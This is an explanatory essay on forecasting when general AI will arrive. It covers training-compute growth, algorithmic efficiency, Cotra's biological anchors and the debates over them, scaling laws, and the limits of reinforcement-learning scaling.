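# Compute growth, capability gains and the arrival of general AI

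## What compute, capability and general AI mean in a forecast

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline, and usually gives a probability distribution over years rather than a single date. Many timelines start from two trends. Developers have increased the computing power used to train their largest models several-fold each year, and scores on tests of AI capability have risen fast. Whether either trend can yield an arrival date depends a good deal on what "compute", "capability" and "general AI" mean, and not all forecasters define them the same way.

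### Training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as a guess at the next word. During training, software compares the outputs with reference data, adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, and repeats the cycle over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any model for which it has an estimate. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 16,000 years to do this,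 so developers spread the work over very many chips.

Training compute has grown exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each period rather than by a constant amount. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every six months reaches 200 after half a year, 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. Its doubling time is six months, and its yearly growth factor is 4. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so fivefold yearly growth gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Forecasters also measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten; a fivefold rise is 0.7 orders of magnitude.

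Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, those using the most compute at the time, has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), or about 10,000-fold in all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a rate of about 4× a year, but for the largest machine-learning runs of every kind over the last decade. Over six years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by about 4,100, while growth of 5× a year multiplies it by about 15,600.

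Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and the rest largely from better chips. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5× a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 5.2× a year, which is close to the observed rate.

The fivefold figure is a long-run average since 2020 and may not describe the latest year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that draws on papers from as late as November 2025, says capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The October 2026 update of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that developers have scaled up pretraining (the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text) somewhat more slowly because other methods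 had begun to yield better results.

Growth rates for different measures of compute are easy to mix up, but one cannot simply be used in place of another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. This spending covers experiments and inference (running finished models) as well as training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" to mean only inference compute, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

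### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers have improved algorithmic efficiency as well as increasing compute. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues cite AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012: the compute needed to match its score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has since fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, a result that needs 900 units of compute today would need 100 in two years.

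Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so a developer who doubles both has four times the effective compute. 80,000 Hours multiplies 4× for compute by 3× for efficiency to get 12× a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×, or one order of magnitude, a year.

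The efficiency factor in these products is much less certain than the compute factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree fairly well: a halving of the required compute every eight months (about 2.8× a year) from Epoch AI, a 2025 guess of about 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3× a year from a 2025 analysis of open models by Gundlach and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of about 6× a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an estimate of 60×, which would halve the compute needed for a given capability level every two months.

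The usual method explains some of the spread. An analyst picks a performance level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fits a line to the falling compute requirement. Developers often keep their training compute secret and tests go out of date quickly, so the line may have only a handful of models behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless use of this approach could report a gain of 5^12×, or about 240 million×, a year by annualising a fivefold saving made within a single month. The published estimates and their error bars range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, according to Epoch AI's newsletter post. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, that interval would put the growth of effective compute between 10× and 250× a year.

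There may be no single figure for algorithmic efficiency, because the gain can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs, an older type of network for text, with Transformers, the type behind current language models. According to the newsletter post, the Transformer's compute saving was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, and extending the same line to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000-fold. The post's author is rightly suspicious of the last figure, which comes from extrapolating over roughly five orders of magnitude. The paper suggests that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress could come to only 20×, less than the 32× that hardware gained over ten years under Moore's law.

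If efficiency gains do depend on scale in this way, simply multiplying compute by efficiency is misleading. Some of the apparent improvement in methods would come from larger training runs, and slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains.

### Capability, and the several things called general AI

Capability means what a system can do. Researchers measure it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

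In Tadepalli's model of AI research, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. The model treats neither as a substitute for the other. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to many copies of a weak model competing with one strong model. A developer can use an efficiency gain to train a stronger model, but running today's models on less compute does not in itself bring them closer to doing the work they cannot yet do.

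In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AGI "a family of related concepts" rather than one threshold. They cite OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Genewein and colleagues define it as performing at least as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.

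The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. In its survey of April and May 2026, the system must be commercially available and able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system only as good as an average accountant, lawyer and programmer might well count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, but it would fail this definition in all three occupations. The survey asked when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist.

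Definitions can also be too strict in one respect and too loose in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, because it includes robotics, which an AI could lack and still do most remote office work, but does not require long projects or new scientific insight.

The meaning of a term can vary even within one report. The RAND report describes "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart.

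Some of that gap concerns what happens after the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Compute and benchmark trends bear most directly on when the capability first exists.

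### From a trend to a date

To predict from compute growth when general AI will arrive, a forecaster needs five claims, each building on the one before it.

1. Compute grows: developers keep putting more of it into training.
2. Compute raises capability. The main evidence here comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to compute, data and model size.
3. Measured gains reflect real capability, so that a model with a higher score is also better at work outside the test.
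4. That capability lies on the way to general AI, and is not merely skill at something adjacent.
5. The trend lasts long enough to reach the goal.

Good evidence for one step in a forecast from compute to general AI does not support the next step. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, consider the amount of compute available at a given time fairly tractable to estimate, because it has grown steadily for a decade or longer, but they find it hard to settle how compute translates into capability.

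The 80,000 Hours case for AGI by 2030 covers each step from compute growth to capability gains to general AI. The article argues that existing trends could be enough to reach AGI if they continue for another one to five years, and that investment and research effort cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. This argument depends heavily on the step from capability gains to general AI. The article also gives what its author considers the strongest counterargument, which is that models may become superhuman at well-defined tasks such as mathematics and coding, yet stay poor at long, ill-defined work whose answers can't be checked quickly. They may even start from so low a level at such work that another four years of progress would not be enough.

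That objection concerns how far there is to go, which is a separate matter from how fast the field is moving. The relation between them is the ordinary one for a journey:

time left = distance left / speed

Distance and speed have to be in the same units, and the speed has to hold for the rest of the way. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI needed 10,000 times the effective compute of today's models. The distance would be four orders of magnitude, which would take four years to cover at one order of magnitude a year. Compute trends help estimate the speed, but they can't show that the distance is 10,000 times. Benchmark trends help estimate the distance because a score measures a model's current capability, but they give the distance left only if we know where general AI falls on the same scale.

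Two arguments about how far away general AI is lead to opposite conclusions. The first, the zero-baseline argument, is that AI has made no progress towards general AI, whatever it has gained on other tasks. On this view, even very fast growth brings general AI no closer, because any growth rate applied to zero gives zero.

On the distance-travelled view, benchmark gains show what share of the distance from some starting point to general AI the field has covered. If that share is large and gains are still coming quickly, general AI is probably near.

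## Turning compute growth into an arrival date

The most direct way to measure the distance left to general AI is to estimate how much training compute it would require. A forecaster estimates this requirement for the methods of some reference year, usually as a wide probability distribution, and then projects how much effective compute a developer could afford in each later year. If R is the requirement and A(t) the effective compute affordable in year t, then:

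P(general AI is affordable by year t) = P(R ≤ A(t))

This is the probability that compute is sufficient, which is not quite the probability that general AI exists. A developer might have enough compute but lack data or the right training methods, or might first find a method that needs less compute.

### A worked crossing date

If the requirement is a single number and growth is steady, the date takes one line of arithmetic:

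years needed = log(R / C) / log(g)

The largest training run so far is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP is 2,000 times larger, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. If the compute of the largest run grows 5× a year, it gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and reaches that requirement in about 4.7 years. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 8.3 orders of magnitude away and takes about 11.9 years. Counting from 2025, the arrival dates are roughly 2030 and 2037.

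Each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the compute requirement moves the date by only 1.4 years, so a 100,000-fold disagreement moves it by about seven years. A forecast can therefore be informative even if its author barely knows the requirement, but this depends on fast growth. If compute grew only 1.5× a year, each order of magnitude would move the date by 5.7 years, and the same disagreement would move it by 28 years.

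A forecaster who uses a distribution for the compute requirement, instead of a single number, gets a probability for each year. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the five orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^35. The probability that compute suffices is zero for the first 4.7 years, reaches 20% after 6.2 years and 40% after 7.6, and then rises by 20 percentage points every 1.4 years until it reaches 100%.

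If effective compute instead grows 10× a year, a requirement of 10^30 FLOP takes 3.3 years to reach and one of 10^35 takes 8.3. These results can be compared with the earlier dates only if both calculations start from the same model and define R as the compute that general AI would need with 2025 methods. Physical compute must also grow at the same 5× a year, so algorithmic efficiency doubles each year. After 3.3 years, the largest training run would then use about 10^29 physical FLOP with methods about ten times as efficient as those of 2025, making it equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2025 methods. A forecaster who had chosen 10^30 because future methods will be better could not also use the tenfold rate, since that would count the same improvement twice.

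### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. Cotra warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that its estimates were "very much in flux".

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would do this when run in many copies. This defines TAI by its impact rather than its ability, though Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long explainer of Cotra's report, thinks that having such an impact would probably take an AI about as smart as a human.

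Nobody knows how much compute such a model needs. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain may be some guide to how much is needed to produce an artificial equivalent. There are several ways to count the computation behind a brain, and they give very different totals.

The lifetime anchor is based on how much computation a person's brain does while growing up. Alexander multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence to get 10^24 FLOP, not far above the 10^23 or so that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's median is much higher, at about 10^28, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. One reason for the higher figure is that human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts. Another is that a very low requirement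 would imply a good chance that existing systems were already transformative.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Alexander reconstructs it by multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 FLOP. The calculation treats the average animal as a nematode worm.

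The three neural network anchors concern the cost of training a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain. Another Open Philanthropy researcher, Joe Carlsmith, had put the brain at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. A middle value of 10^15 follows from about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second and doing about one operation per firing. Cotra added a factor of ten, because AI seemed somewhat less efficient than nature, and assumed a network of about 10^15 parameters. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much data a network of that size would need. As Alexander presents it, the result is:

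training compute = H × 10^30 FLOP

H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes no more than a second for playing a slot machine but may take ten years for founding a company. H describes the training process, so it differs from a finished model's time horizon. Cotra considered short horizons of 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium horizons of up to a million seconds (12 days) and long horizons of up to a billion seconds (32 years). She named H as the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

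The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing speed, but it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and assumes a long horizon. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, not among the brains directly, and that human researchers might be able to do something similar.

Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

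| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. Alexander reverses the short and long horizon weights, giving them 20% and 15% respectively. He also gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP for the three neural network anchors, apparently because he uses the bottom of each range of H where Epoch AI uses the middle. Neither difference matters much overall. With either set of weights, the running total from the smallest requirement to the largest passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor.

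To project what developers could afford, Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as methods improved, and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

An example with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP shows how these assumptions combine. At the 2020 price of about $1 per 10^17 FLOP, the training run would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more money than exists. Under these assumptions, the price of compute halves eight times by 2040. If the required compute also halves every 2.5 years, the total cost falls by a factor of about 65,000, to $153 billion. Spending doubles seven and a half times between 2025 and 2040, reaching $181 billion, which is enough to pay for the training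 run.

Cotra put most of her probability on requirements above 10^33, so her median was later, at 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In her model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031 and about 78% by 2100. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the first few years, when regulation or other bottlenecks could hold back a developer with enough compute, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other paths by then.

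Alexander changed several inputs at once to see how far the median would move. He reweighted the anchors, cut maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed both economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes bring the date forward and others push it back, so their effects partly cancel, and the result does not show how much the median depends on any one of them.

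### A requirement without biology

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which derives the compute requirement from scaling laws for language models rather than from comparisons with the brain.

A language model's prediction error, or loss, has two parts. One part is irreducible, because human writing is not fully predictable even for a perfect model. The other part, call it ε, shrinks as developers use more compute and data. The reducible part also measures how easy it is to tell the model's writing from a human's. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it gives the average amount of evidence that an ideal judge would gain about who wrote the passage. To become confident at odds of K to 1, the judge needs to read about:

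tokens needed = ln K / ε

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 460 tokens if ε is 0.01 and about 4,600 if ε is 0.001. A forecaster can therefore choose a length of text, such as the length of a scientific paper, work out how small ε must be for the judge to still be unsure after reading that much, and use the scaling law to find the compute that makes ε that small. A model that can write papers indistinguishable from those of human scientists can presumably do much of the work scientists do to write them.

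The method gives something like an upper limit on the compute requirement, because a model could do valuable work long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. Human judges are also worse than ideal ones, so the requirement is lower still if the model only has to fool humans.

The Direct Approach avoids guesses about synapses and nematodes, but it still requires a judgement about text length. This choice plays much the same part as Cotra's H and can matter just as much. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts ε by 30%, making the model indistinguishable over passages ten times as long would take about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. The estimate also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the training runs used to fit it, and that a model can learn the work in question by imitating text.

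### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejects the biological approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written mostly as an imaginary dialogue, begins with an earlier forecast of the same type. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010, and predicted strong AI around then. The hardware arrived in 2008, close to his predicted date, but without strong AI.

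Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. The brain gives a single data point about what evolution needed, and evolution's methods were quite unlike those of engineers. He compares predicting the date from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI should run on 20 watts too, or that it would arrive once computers could draw that much power. The energy argument is clearly absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the computing argument seems plausible only because we know less about that difference.

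Cotra's model accounts for better methods by assuming that the compute required falls steadily. Yudkowsky replies that new methods are often different in kind, and that treating them as reductions in the compute needed gives strange results when applied to the past. By his reckoning, if the compute required halves every two to three years, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute. He finds this unbelievable. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, did not yet work well in 2006. Adding layers to a neural network usually made it fail to train, so researchers could not have made good use of the extra compute.

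This objection seems right, because a single rate of algorithmic progress cannot describe the change from a method that doesn't benefit from more compute to one that does. But the objection is less damaging to a forecast made after such a change, provided that the new method keeps improving with scale.

Cotra's defenders say that the objection rests on a misreading of the calculation's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. Cotra similarly argues in her report that once developers can afford to train a huge model by known methods, they can build transformative AI either that way or by any cheaper way they have found in the meantime. New methods could then only bring the date forward, so the forecast would be a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI will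 probably have arrived.

Yudkowsky replies that a route is only an upper bound if it works. In 2021 he suspected that the architecture behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. But he also thought Cotra's dates were too late, and his imaginary opponents object that these two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If known methods could never produce general AI, better ones might arrive before 2050 or long after, and the calculation would not show that 2050 is too late. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He says the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that he expects an earlier one because of his own model of AI progress.

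So the disagreement is largely about whether methods roughly like today's would produce general AI given enough compute. Events since 2021 somewhat support the defenders. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that scaling laws have mostly held and that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. But developers have not yet trained a model with anything close to the compute that most of Cotra's anchors require, so nobody has tested the bound at that scale.

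### What the forecast got wrong

By early 2026, most forecasters thought a median in the 2050s was much too late, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. In his retrospective, Alexander considers which inputs were responsible, relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

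Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute. A smaller error was leaving out that developers tend to run their largest training jobs for longer. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which the model assumed would improve by about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, or a tripling each year.

Alexander puts the expected growth of effective compute at 3.6× a year and the actual growth at 10.7×. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, effective compute growing from 2020 reaches it in about 2042 at the expected rate and about 2032 at the actual rate. Correcting only the growth in algorithmic efficiency, from 1.3× to 3× a year, raises the expected rate to 8.3× and moves the date to 2033, which is almost all of the change. The exact size of these effects is less certain than the calculation suggests, because Alexander also gives 3.6×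 as the actual growth of physical compute, and one of the two uses may be a slip.

The full model's median arrival date moved by more. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the median moved forward another 13 years, to 2030.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, because many researchers had been working directly on image recognition and nobody could work directly on a transformative model that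 did not exist. Her caution explains only part of the error, because even a halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7× a year, well below 3×.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. This may be only part of the explanation, since Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about threefold a year for the same AlexNet task. Hernandez and Brown had only six models to work with, and Cotra knew of just one other systematic study.

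Two critics had come close to identifying the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, chiefly the continuation of Moore's law, and briefly mentioned the thin basis for the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, and objected that Cotra had treated efficiency and price trends as fixed values rather than distributions. Hobbhahn's objection holds up well, because Cotra had spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but allowed little uncertainty about how fast these trends would move. The effect of an error in those rates grows with every year of the forecast.

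Alexander argues that the anchors themselves held up better. He says the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. A rough calculation supports this. If methods improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, which counts against that anchor, but not decisively, because its distribution is so wide. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 5.4 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's figure. At 10.7× growth a year, reaching it would take a little over five years, which again gives a date of about 2030.

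None of this shows that 2030 is correct, because Alexander is comparing the corrected model with what forecasters now expect, and transformative AI has not arrived. The retrospective does show that Cotra's model had the wrong rate of progress toward the compute needed for transformative AI, but not whether its estimate of that requirement was right. If the estimate is badly wrong, correcting the rate would still give a badly wrong date.

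### When there is no requirement

The growth trend is equally compatible with general AI requiring 10^30 FLOP or 10^41 FLOP, so the requirement has to be estimated from other evidence. Cotra based her estimate on brains and evolution, and Barnett and Besiroglu based theirs on prediction error.

Someone who thinks that no amount of compute would produce general AI with present methods is in effect setting R to infinity. A(t) then never reaches R, so compute growth gives no arrival date. If a forecaster gives this view 60% probability and spreads the other 40% over Cotra's anchors, the forecast probability that general AI has arrived can never exceed 40%, however fast compute grows. The forecast therefore has no median arrival date.

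The arrival date of general AI depends on when researchers find methods that would work, and they might do so next year or in fifty years. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's framework can still accommodate a sceptic who thinks data, not compute, is the bottleneck. The sceptic would put much of the probability on very large compute requirements and replace the trend in algorithmic efficiency with one for improvements in data gathering. The framework does allow this, but the date would then come mostly from the data trend, and the sceptic would need separate evidence for how fast that trend is moving and how far it has to go.

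## Whether more compute brings more general ability

A compute requirement for general AI can only give a date if extra compute keeps making models more capable. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which usually have this form:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

L(C) is the prediction error of a model trained with compute C, and L∞ is the part of that error that no amount of compute can remove. The rest, a × C^(−α), shrinks as compute grows. Researchers train a series of smaller models, measure their errors and choose the values of L∞, a and α that best fit those measurements.

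If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, and a developer whose training runs grow 5× a year would need 8.6 years to reach that scale.

Small differences in the exponent have large effects over such distances. In the earlier example for the Direct Approach, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by 30%, which implies an exponent of about 0.15. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, but with an exponent of 0.05 it takes 20. Different exponents can often fit the same set of models, because treating more of the error as irreducible raises the exponent fitted to the rest.

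Scaling laws have worked well within their range. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) cites OpenAI's statement that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Genewein and colleagues also call scaling laws highly predictive over limited ranges, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

### What prediction error leaves out

Prediction error is an average over every token in a large body of text. A model can lower it by recalling more names, copying an author's style more closely or following an argument better, and the average alone doesn't show which it did.

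Steady improvement in one skill can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. To predict when models will be able to do such a task, a forecaster would have to know how many steps it takes and how reliability on each step depends on average prediction error, and nobody knows either of these for most real work.

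The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this gap central to their 2024 criticism of scaling forecasts, on the site AI as Normal Technology. They argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about what it can do, and that no known law governs which abilities emerge with scale. They leaned towards the view that language models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data, in which case more data eventually stops helping because it adds no new kinds of task. They also thought developers were close to running out of good data. They estimated that transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube would yield far fewer tokens than the 15 trillion Meta had already used to train Llama 3. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general AI.

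Two years later, the criticism holds up only partly. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed early that a developer's biggest model was often no longer its best, and this remained true of several later models. They also thought that self-play, in which a system learns from data it generates itself, might help with writing code, though they expected such domains to be exceptions. Training on a model's own attempts has worked best in code and mathematics. Their doubts about unfamiliar tasks look weaker after the mathematical results of 2026, discussed below. The claim about scaling alone remains untested, because the leading developers changed their methods as well as their scale.

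Patel's essay is an imagined debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer argues that good prediction requires understanding, since a model can hardly guess the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* without some grasp of gene-centred evolution. Training on code also makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it learns something more general than code. The sceptic replies that language models already beat people at predicting the next token but are still far less capable overall. This is a good reason not to infer general ability directly from prediction error. Lower error may still bring general ability, though, and the gain in reasoning from training on code is some evidence that it does.

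### Where recent gains came from

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. OpenAI increased its pre-training compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, this increase would only have halved it. But GPT-1 struggled to write a coherent paragraph, while GPT-4 could write working programs. A modest fall in error can therefore accompany a large change in ability.

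GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, disappointed many people. Scaling still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and uses it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

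The most important of these was reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that worked. From about September 2024, this taught language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. RL is part of post-training, the stage after pre-training. Post-training had previously used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training.

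Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. This saving helps explain why GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, outperformed it on coding, search and many other useful tasks.

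OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute and post-training data to do this well on such a large model, and that competitors were pressing it to release something soon.

The smaller training run did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Researchers use experiments to find better algorithms and training data, so some of the gain that forecasters attribute to algorithmic efficiency also depends on compute. A forecaster who counts only the final training run omits the compute used for experiments.

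The gains from these sources also overlap. RL teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes more inference compute every time someone uses the model. Larger pre-training runs produce models that solve hard problems at least occasionally, and RL needs some successes to reward. Patel's believer said in 2023 that a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can learn from that success until it succeeds ten times, then ninety. His sceptic objected that nobody had used RL to increase a language model's underlying abilities. The reasoning models that followed make that objection much harder to defend for mathematics and code.

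### How poorly reinforcement learning scales

Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) may have taken little compute mainly because developers started from such a low level of it. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analyses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models and concludes that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as 100-fold growth in inference compute.

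His main evidence is two charts showing the accuracy of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Results for the later models o3 and GPT-5 broadly fit this pattern.

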